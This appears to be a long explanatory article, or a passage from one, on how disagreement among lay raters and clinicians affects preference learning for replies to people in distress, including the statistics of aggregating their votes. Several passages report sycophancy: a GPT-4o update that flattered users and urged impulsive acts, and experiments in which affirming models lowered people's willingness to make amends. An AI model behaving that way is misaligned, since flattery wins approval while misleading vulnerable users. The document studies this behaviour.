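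The significance tests probably also overstate the evidence that traits matter. The regression on traits gave each prompt its own baseline, but not each rater. If one man rates everything harshly, his 150 ratings count as 150 separate pieces of evidence about men, when they are closer to one.

Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of offensive-language ratings and gave each rater a baseline. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of these, POPQUORN, had found demographic effects, but it did not include rater baselines. Maurer and colleagues' method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so small differences between groups may still exist. Ali and colleagues also included rater baselines, so their results don't have the weakness of the earlier POPQUORN analysis.

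Some combinations of characteristics did matter. In a dataset of hate speech ratings, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative, but higher ratings if they were liberal. Averaging over all raters would hide both patterns. But such combinations need checking on new raters, because when Maurer and colleagues split another dataset's raters into two demographically similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both groups was a moral attitude, how much raters cared about protecting vulnerable people.

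A more direct test is to have a model predict the judgments of people absent from its training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations, for a total of 2,614 raters and about 147,000 ratings. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a given rater would rate a given text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

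When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographic details improved predictions. The rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographic details to it brought no clear further gain. For new raters, demographic details made almost no difference.

The explanation seems to be that a demographic description can work like an ID number. One of the five datasets had just one non-binary white rater aged 40–44 with a college degree, so a model that saw this description could learn that person's habits. Demographic details helped mainly with raters whose descriptions were unique, and helped little with raters who shared a description with many others, where a real link between demographics and judgments should have shown up. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that people with rare profiles have had more formative experiences.

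Some studies reach the opposite conclusion. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that adding either demographic details or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that earlier work failed because it looked at one characteristic at a time. They combined several, including education, politics, age and race, and report an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.725 for predicting individual hate speech labels, compared with 0.608 for their best model without demographic details.

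That gain depended on how the text was encoded. With two other encodings, a model that saw only the text scored about 0.70, and demographic details added only about 0.01. On a second dataset, of toxic comments, they added between 0.03 and 0.04. Of the 2,316 raters in the hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in the training set, so Zhang and Çöltekin's model could have used combinations of details to identify individuals. Their results therefore don't show that demographics would help predict the ratings of people outside the training set.

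A person's own earlier ratings are a better guide. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores on 100 prompts, it predicted that person's scores on the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. With average scores from all raters instead, the error was about 25 points. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters don't always repeat their own scores, so even a perfect method would make some errors.

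### Experience and mood

Demographic categories may predict poorly because they only roughly reflect what people have lived through. In the PluriHarms data, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, one of the strongest trait effects. But this correlation relies on self-reports and comes from the regression without rater baselines.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested the role of experience more directly. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had a relevant background, such as having migrated. These raters found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the others did (3.38 versus 2.97 out of 5), but the two groups did not detectably differ in how harmful they judged the posts to be.

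Sixty of the 104 raters, some with relevant backgrounds and some without, did an exercise before rating. They read about a contested situation, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and answered a chatbot's questions about their own connection to the subject. The system then wrote a first-person summary of their answers, which they could reread while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for raters who did not do the exercise. They also agreed less with one another, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11 for the rest. Both values are very low because the researchers had chosen posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently.

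Munir and colleagues conclude that an experience affects ratings only when something brings it to mind. If the same is true of grief, a widowed rater's judgment of reply A could depend on whether anything has just reminded them of the death.

The study is too small and too indirect to establish this. People who had just discussed their lives with a chatbot may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. The background categories were also crude. For example, any woman counted as having relevant experience for the posts about gender and sexuality. The lack of a difference between backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that experience alone doesn't matter.

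There is even less evidence about mood. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people who label misogynistic tweets, one worker said that on a day when everyone seemed too sensitive, they might label a tweet as not hateful. Another described having to leave the computer about every half hour while working on hate speech. These are self-reports, with no measurement of mood to compare with the labels. There seems to be no experiment on whether a rater's bereavement or mood that day changes how they rate replies to someone in distress.

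### Whom to recruit

Ali and colleagues argue that safety judgments reflect particular demographic perspectives, and that developers should keep checking which groups dominate their data. The statistical reason is that if groups differ on average, an unbalanced panel skews the average rating that the model learns from. The political reason is that people affected by a model should have a say in how it behaves, and this would hold even if a rater's age or gender did not predict their ratings at all.

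A badly unbalanced panel is worth avoiding but easy to end up with. Ali and colleagues aimed for balance, but 44% of their participants were between 18 and 30 and only 4% were over 60. A panel that young would be a poor choice for judging replies to widowers, most of whom are older.

Developers can also focus their recruiting on texts that groups are likely to judge differently. Maurer and colleagues suggest asking many women of different backgrounds to rate texts containing slurs against women, and collecting fewer ratings of texts that most groups judge alike.

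The main objection to demographic quotas is that they can miss the experience that matters. If 5% of adults have been widowed, a random panel of ten would have no widowed member about 60% of the time. Quotas for gender, ethnicity and politics would hardly change this, though a quota for older people would help. No demographic quota would ensure that a panel includes someone who has been suicidal.

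A developer could instead ask raters whether they have been bereaved and recruit those who have. Asking just before the task might change the ratings, so Munir and colleagues put such questions to their comparison group only after the rating was finished. Bereaved raters might still split 6–4 between A and B, since one might remember being grateful that somebody asked about suicide and another might remember being hurt by the question.

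## Clinicians, lay raters and the person in distress

Bereaved raters may disagree about what the widower needs, but a developer could also ask clinicians who help bereaved and suicidal people. If the 6–4 split arose because lay people don't know what he needs, clinicians should agree. In the studies so far, clinicians disagree a lot when they score how good a reply is, but much less when they check whether it contains particular things.

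### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 replies from four language models, each of which had answered the same 90 invented messages. The messages covered ten risks, such as the risk that a reply would support suicidal thoughts, reinforce hallucinations or punish behaviour that comes from ADHD. They varied in severity and directness. In one of the vaguer messages, the writer mentions an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate" and a wife who gives them looks, but never mentions alcohol.

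The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written a reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about potential harm and six about quality. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other examples.

Their agreement was still poor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor, and Jafari and colleagues use a guideline that rates anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to only 0.22 to 0.56.

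The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. One put safety first and generally passed any reply that couldn't hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and so failed safe replies that were cold enough to make the person close the chat. The third stressed culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or what help they can reach, this psychiatrist wanted it to state outright that it is an AI and not a professional.

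Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, that more calibration wouldn't reconcile them, and that an average of their scores doesn't reflect anyone's clinical judgment. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Safety-first psychiatrist | Engagement-minded psychiatrist | Culture-minded psychiatrist |
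| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
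| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

### How much of this is disagreement about replies

Some of the disagreement is only a difference in strictness, which matters less for preference learning than the ICCs suggest. Suppose one rater gives replies A to D scores of 5, 3, 4 and 2, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 2, 3 and 1. They never give the same reply the same score, and this version of the ICC treats that gap as disagreement. But they rank the replies identically and would agree on all six preference pairs, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out when each rater compares two replies.

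The largest gap in the table is on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the model's limits and recommends professional help. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a score of 2. If a developer converted those scores into preferences, about 85% of the possible pairs would be ties rather than votes against the other two psychiatrists.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low, but a constant gap between raters alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another. They also point out that when the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4, the culture-minded one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. That is hardly more than the 92% of all replies to which the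 culture-minded psychiatrist gave a 2.

Strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because on active listening the three averages lie within 0.4 points of each other and the ICC is still below 0.3. Part of the reason may be that most replies were decent. When nearly every score is a 3, 4 or 5, replies differ little, and small disagreements between raters make up most of the variation. The typical score was about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67.

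The harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes them in two conflicting ways. In the rubric, which the psychiatrists could see as they rated, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The discussion of the results treats high scores as meaning more harm, so it describes the culture-minded psychiatrist as finding the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate. If the rubric is right, this psychiatrist found them the least harmful, and the engagement-minded psychiatrist saw the most potential for harm. A rater can consistently judge a reply harmless and not much use, but this is a different outlook from the one the paper describes.

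The disagreement over boundaries may also come partly from the rubric's wording. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that suggests seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. In the interviews, the culture-minded psychiatrist reported giving high scores only when the reply included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI, while the safety-first one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If the researchers had asked about the reminder and the referral separately, the two psychiatrists might have agreed on whether each was present and differed only on whether the reminder matters.

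Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was highest on the most safety-critical items, suicide and self-harm, but in their data it was slightly higher on hallucinations. The average distance between a score and the three-rater mean was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. The other six risks ranged from 0.461 for ADHD to 0.495. A test of the gap between suicide and ADHD gave a p-value of about 0.02, but this is weak evidence because ADHD had the lowest disagreement of the ten risks and each risk had only 36 replies. The broader pattern is more convincing, since the four risks with the most disagreement all involve psychosis, suicide or self-harm.

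This evidence doesn't show that the psychiatrists' differences are irreducible. Each of them scored each reply only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same scores a month later. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effects of an outlook can't be separated from the habits of the person who holds it. The engagement-minded psychiatrist explained that rating a reply means imagining who will receive it, and that different raters may imagine different people. A real patient's history might resolve some of those differences, but this study used single invented messages with no history.

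### Clinicians answering narrower questions

In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI says psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the chatbot. These clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. InstructGPT's contractors, who compared replies to mostly ordinary prompts, agreed at a similar rate of 73%.

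How good 71–77% is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians call half of the replies desirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If they call 80% desirable, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. Both rates are assumptions, because OpenAI's report doesn't give the real one. OpenAI picked challenging conversations, which may have kept the share of desirable replies well below 80%.

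The highest agreement among clinicians comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which tested VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. VERA-MH simulates conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 conversations, three per conversation. They filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of scoring broad qualities. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Alpha was 0.77, and any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time.

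Clinicians agreed much less when they used an earlier version of the benchmark. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The questions have since become narrower, and a flow structure guides the rater through them. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits these changes with helping AI judges agree with clinicians, and they may have helped clinicians agree with one another too. The clinicians in the later study also trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. They all worked for one employer, so a more varied group might agree less.

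The most common disagreement between these clinicians was also the most extreme. In about 5% of all comparisons between two clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as having high potential for harm. The scoring rule probably contributes to this, because the most severe item a clinician ticks decides the whole rating. Two clinicians who differ on one item, such as whether the user needed a crisis line, can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

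Clinicians can also agree on a checklist rating without agreeing on what a good reply is. The VERA-MH rubric requires a direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts whenever there is potential risk, and crisis resources when they are indicated. If the clinicians took the widower's message as a sign of risk, reply B would probably get the worst rating twice, once for not asking and once for not giving a crisis line. Three clinicians could agree on those ratings even if one of them thought B was the better reply. The rubric already contains an answer to the question that divides the ten raters, just as OpenAI's written guides to desired behaviour contain answers to some questions.

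Developers can use narrow questions to find out whether clinicians disagree about what a reply does or about whether it should do it. Only the second kind of disagreement has to do with clinical philosophy. These questions are worth asking even if longer calibration would only make experts conform to one another, as Jafari and colleagues argue.

### What lay raters notice

Most raters in preference learning aren't clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* tested whether lay raters notice the same things in a supportive reply as people with clinical training.

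The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts venting or asking for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for nine behaviours, and a statistical analysis sorted these behaviours into three groups. Soothing means validating feelings, calming the writer down or affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation, explaining the psychology behind it or gently questioning the writer's moral judgment. Endorsing mostly means agreeing with the writer's account of other people's motives, of who is to blame or of how things will turn out.

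A reply can soothe the widower and validate his grief without endorsing his view of the future. For example, it can say that life must feel pointless without his wife, rather than that it is pointless.

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default model did. The friend also endorsed more than the default (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist endorsed a little less (by 0.10) and reframed more.

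Two raters from a university's counselling programme then scored 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 American adults without this training each read one post with its three replies. They scored the same behaviours, as well as how helpful and desirable each reply was. About three lay raters scored each reply.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
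| Agreement between the lay average and the trained average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Share of behaviours that the lay majority noticed, when both trained raters had | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Share that the lay majority marked absent, when both trained raters had | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Training clearly helped with soothing and reframing, but endorsing was hard for everyone. Individual lay raters barely agreed on it, and as a group they missed 40% of the instances that both trained raters found.

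The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.73 for the default. So a developer who trained on helpfulness ratings would have no reason to favour the therapist's replies, even though those replies endorsed less and reframed more.

The evidence that lay raters miss endorsement is weaker than the 60% figure suggests. That figure comes from 18 of 30 instances, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. It also excludes instances on which the two trained raters disagreed, and they disagreed often about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. On this behaviour, the lay average matched the trained average about as well as the trained raters matched each other, although averaging removes some of the noise and so makes the first comparison look better.

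The lay raters may have been right to find the replies equally helpful. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, which might not noticeably change how helpful a reply is. Endorsement can also be the right response, for instance to someone whose employer really has treated them unfairly. The study didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel or act worse, and the raters were reading about a stranger's problems.

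Lay people and clinicians sometimes have the same preferences. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, a 2025 paper comparing language models' answers with human therapists', found that general users and therapists both rated the models' answers more highly. If lay raters prefer polished and encouraging text for the wrong reasons, some clinicians may too.

### What people like and what helps them

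The evidence that people like replies that do them no good is better when the replies concern their own conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

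People who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back to it. The pattern was the same in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in conflicts in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. Telling them the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

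These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and being less willing to apologise isn't obviously a harm for someone who was in the right. The conflicts were also deliberately mild, so the experiments don't show what flattery does to someone who is grieving or suicidal. They do show that people can prefer advice that leaves them less inclined to make up with a friend.

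Feeling better during a conversation is also a poor sign of lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to models that were relationship-seeking to varying degrees. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood at first, but the effect faded over repeated conversations, and psychosocial health didn't improve.

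OpenAI ran into the same problem with a released product. By 25 April 2025 it had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

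Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who were experienced model designers and not clinicians, felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that users' ratings can look good while a model is getting worse in ways that matter to people in distress. Users usually give a thumbs-up within moments of a reply, long before anyone can tell whether the reply helped. The episode does not prove that training on users' approval makes a model sycophantic, although it is often treated as proof. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

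### Who can know what a good reply is

The argument for using clinicians as raters is that a reply can have consequences that neither the user nor a lay rater will see at the time. Clinicians may anticipate them because they have met people whose treatment came too late. The safety-first psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the example of telling someone they are doing fine, which might feel supportive but delay treatment for years.

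But a clinician normally has a patient's face, voice and history to go on, and can see them again next week. A widower's single message offers none of this. Even in person, clinicians predict suicide poorly. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgment was only marginally better than chance. This doesn't necessarily count against reply A, because if nobody can tell which mourners are suicidal, it may be sensible to ask all of them. Experience of asking in person is only indirect evidence of whether the question does more good than harm when it comes from a chatbot.

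Lay raters know how a message sounds to someone without clinical training, which is how most users will read it. If several of them find reply A cold, some widowers probably will too, and a man who closes the chat won't see the crisis line. There are also far more lay raters than psychiatrists, so a developer can collect many opinions of the same reply. But lay raters are bystanders. They judge a reply by what they would say to a man like this, or what they imagine they would want to hear, and face no consequences if they are wrong. Adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of what bystanders think, but bystanders could still be mistaken.

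Only the widower knows what he meant by seeing no point in going on, so on that question at least, he has the strongest claim. It's also his life, and he may have good reasons to dislike a reply that a clinician would approve of. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support, most of them already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) found the same worry among some of the 53 people it surveyed about using AI in a mental health crisis, along with a lack of access to professionals. A reply that immediately sends such a person to someone else may confirm their fear of being a burden.

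Respondents in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey ranked honesty above warmth, but this preference may not protect them much against flattery, because people can want honesty and still fail to notice when they aren't getting it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the affirming model as objective, fair or honest.

The survey also found that the more serious people's condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to bring in crisis help. This result can support either side of the argument over reply A. These people may have called crisis lines before and know that the call didn't help. Or avoiding help may be part of what puts them in danger, in which case a model that learned from their preferences would offer the least help to those at greatest risk. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year also reported relying more on AI, and reported more AI behaviour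 that made harm easier, than the others. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and Nguyen interviewed saw contact with other people as essential in a crisis. The paper suggests that a chatbot should prepare someone for that contact while calming them down. Reply C is closer to this than A or B, though it would also need to ask whom the man could talk to.

A developer could ask the widower again a month later, which would respect his judgment without relying on how he feels in the moment. By then he would know whether the question about suicide had helped him, annoyed him or made no difference, which no clinician or lay rater can tell from the text. But many people wouldn't answer, and anyone who had died by then would be missing from the results.

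## Averaging: majority vote, mean score and pooled comparisons

The developer usually has to turn raters' judgments into a single training target. The common methods are a majority vote, a mean score and pooled comparisons, and they don't all lead to the same preferred reply to the widower's message.

A majority vote keeps only the winner of each pair. If six of ten raters prefer A to B, the developer records "A beat B" and discards the other four votes. For a mean score, the developer averages a reply's ratings from 1 to 5 and trains the reward model to predict that average. Pooled comparisons keep every vote but not the rater's name, and the developer fits one Bradley–Terry score per reply to all the votes together.

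| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority contests won, out of three | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean score | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Bradley–Terry score from pooled votes, with D set to 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 0 |

A wins the majority vote, beating every other reply 6–4. C has the highest mean score because the mean takes account of how strongly each rater prefers one reply to another. Six raters score A one point higher than C, but the other four score it two points lower, so A's total is two points below C's.

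The mean is reliable only if a point on the scale means the same to every rater. If the four raters who dislike A had given it a 3 instead of a 2, A's mean would be 4.2 and A would win, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. Majority vote avoids this problem but can fail to produce an order. Suppose three raters rank the replies A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

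Many prominent projects take a majority vote first and then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the winners, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. When a majority prefers reply A to reply B, the model is fitted as if A had won every comparison between them, so a larger gap between their scores always lowers the penalty.

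### How tuning enlarges a 6–4 split

Pooled votes initially preserve the closeness of a 60–40 split in favor of A over B. If the developer compares only A and B, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference back into a 60% chance that a rater prefers A. The distortion comes later, when the developer tunes the language model.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out how tuning changes the probabilities of two competing replies. The tuned model's probability for a reply is proportional to its starting probability times its vote share raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a vote share of 0.6 is raised to the tenth power. The table shows how often the tuned model gives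 the majority's favourite if the two replies were equally likely at the start.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, a model trained on the ten raters' votes would ask nearly every widower about suicide, even though four of the ten raters preferred a reply that doesn't.

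Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They stress that it happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Using more or better raters would therefore not prevent it.

Raising β to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the result also depends on how often the starting model produces each response. If it produces A 5% of the time and B 95%, the tuned model gives A 7% of the time with β at 1 and 75% with β at 0.1, whereas 60% of raters prefer A.

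These figures describe the ideal end point of training. Developers often stop earlier, and a real model chooses among many possible wordings rather than between two fixed replies. But researchers have seen the same tendency in finished models. Xiao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models often gave the dominant opinion on a question more than 99% of the time.

Both papers propose changing the penalty so that the model is also rewarded for variety. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced Xiao and colleagues' measure of the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the mismatch remained. Slocum and colleagues could match the vote shares in theory but got the best results from a compromise between matching them and ordinary training. A perfect match would also be odd in the widower's case, because chance would decide whether he was asked about suicide.

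### Pooled votes and the Borda count

With more than two replies, pooling changes both which reply wins and by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions.

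When hidden context affects the votes, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores provably rank replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of being preferred to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to each reply.

Once fitting has minimized the total penalty, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Against the same opponents, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the reply with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

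In the worked case, it is easier to count the average number of other replies that each reply beats in raters' rankings. If the developer collects comparisons only among A, B and C, then A averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins, because 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. C averages 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and B averages 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The developer then adds D, the bland condolence.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
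| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average wins among A, B and C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Average wins among all four | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

All ten raters prefer both B and C to D, so B and C each gain a full win. Four raters prefer D to A, so A gains only 0.6 of a win. C now leads, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C and nobody considers D the best reply. Tuning magnifies the change. If β is 0.1 and all the replies start out equally likely, the tuned model produces A 93% of the time when the comparisons exclude D, but C 84% of the time when they include it.

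A second bland condolence would put A in third place, with 2.4 wins to B's 2.8 and C's 3.0. This matters in practice because developers usually sample candidate replies from a language model, and a model that tends to write bland condolences will produce several. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, though the developer must then decide what counts as a close resemblance.

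Raters could also exploit the rule. If the six who favour A claimed to like D second best and B least, A would win with 1.8, ahead of D with 1.6, C with 1.4 and B with 1.2. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, and they would need to know roughly how others were voting. A campaign group rating a public chatbot's replies might have both the motive and the information.

Researchers disagree about whether the Borda count gives good results when everyone is honest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where three of five people like blue best but the Borda count picks red, and calls the result counterintuitive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the rule favours replies that are acceptable to many people over replies that please a narrow majority and annoy the rest. Critics answer that it can favour bland replies for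 the same reason.

The Borda count's choice of C for the widower is easy to defend, since every rater gave C a 4. But C won only because the developer happened to include D, a poor reply, and a method for finding the best compromise shouldn't depend on that.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank replies in the same order as mean scores do if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. This condition describes random error well but not the ten raters, whose scores for A are all well above or well below its mean while their scores for C are identical.

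When the condition fails, a minority with a lot at stake loses most. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer something else, so the model learns not to mention the grant, even to students who can't afford college without it. Training on scores would avoid this if poorer students rated the information highly enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, because some people have extreme preferences about things they shouldn't get.

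Ordinary comparisons don't record how much each person cares, so no method of analysing them can fully solve the problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit users can lose as a result. They assume that each reply would give each user a benefit between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit under that method. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

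In their model, users choose between two replies according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number k. If k is 5, a user who would get a benefit of 1 from one reply and 0 from the other picks the better one 99% of the time.

An invented example shows how the loss arises. Suppose 20% of the people who send the widower's message are in danger. For them, a direct question about suicide has a benefit of 1 and any other reply 0. For the remaining 80%, the question has a benefit of 0 and any other reply 0.1. With k at 5, the people in danger choose the question 99% of the time and the others choose it 38% of the time. Overall, the question gets 50% of the votes, a tie, even though its average benefit is 0.20 and that of the alternatives is 0.08.

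Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is 2.5 when k is 5. For pooled comparisons, the worst case is higher than this but at most its square, or 6.4, provided the tuned model is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model. If it has to stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. A and B may have got their scores mostly from comparisons with a third reply that the starting model hardly ever produces. Those comparisons then settle the choice between A and B, even though they are poor evidence of which one would benefit people more.

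Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting scores, achieves the lowest possible distortion in both settings. It looks for a reply, or a random mixture of replies, that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes. A beats every other reply 6–4, so Nash learning would always choose A. But if the raters' scores measure benefit, A has a slightly lower average than C, so Nash learning isn't the best method in this case, despite having the best guarantee. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities in general. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) constructs an example with groups of almost equal size in which both RLHF and Nash learning give all the probability to a single reply.

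Losses in practice may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's real ratings of four coffees. For the group that Nash learning served worst, distortion averaged 1.28, and a method that took users' groups into account reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is a mild test, though, because few people have a strong need for a particular coffee that everyone else dislikes.

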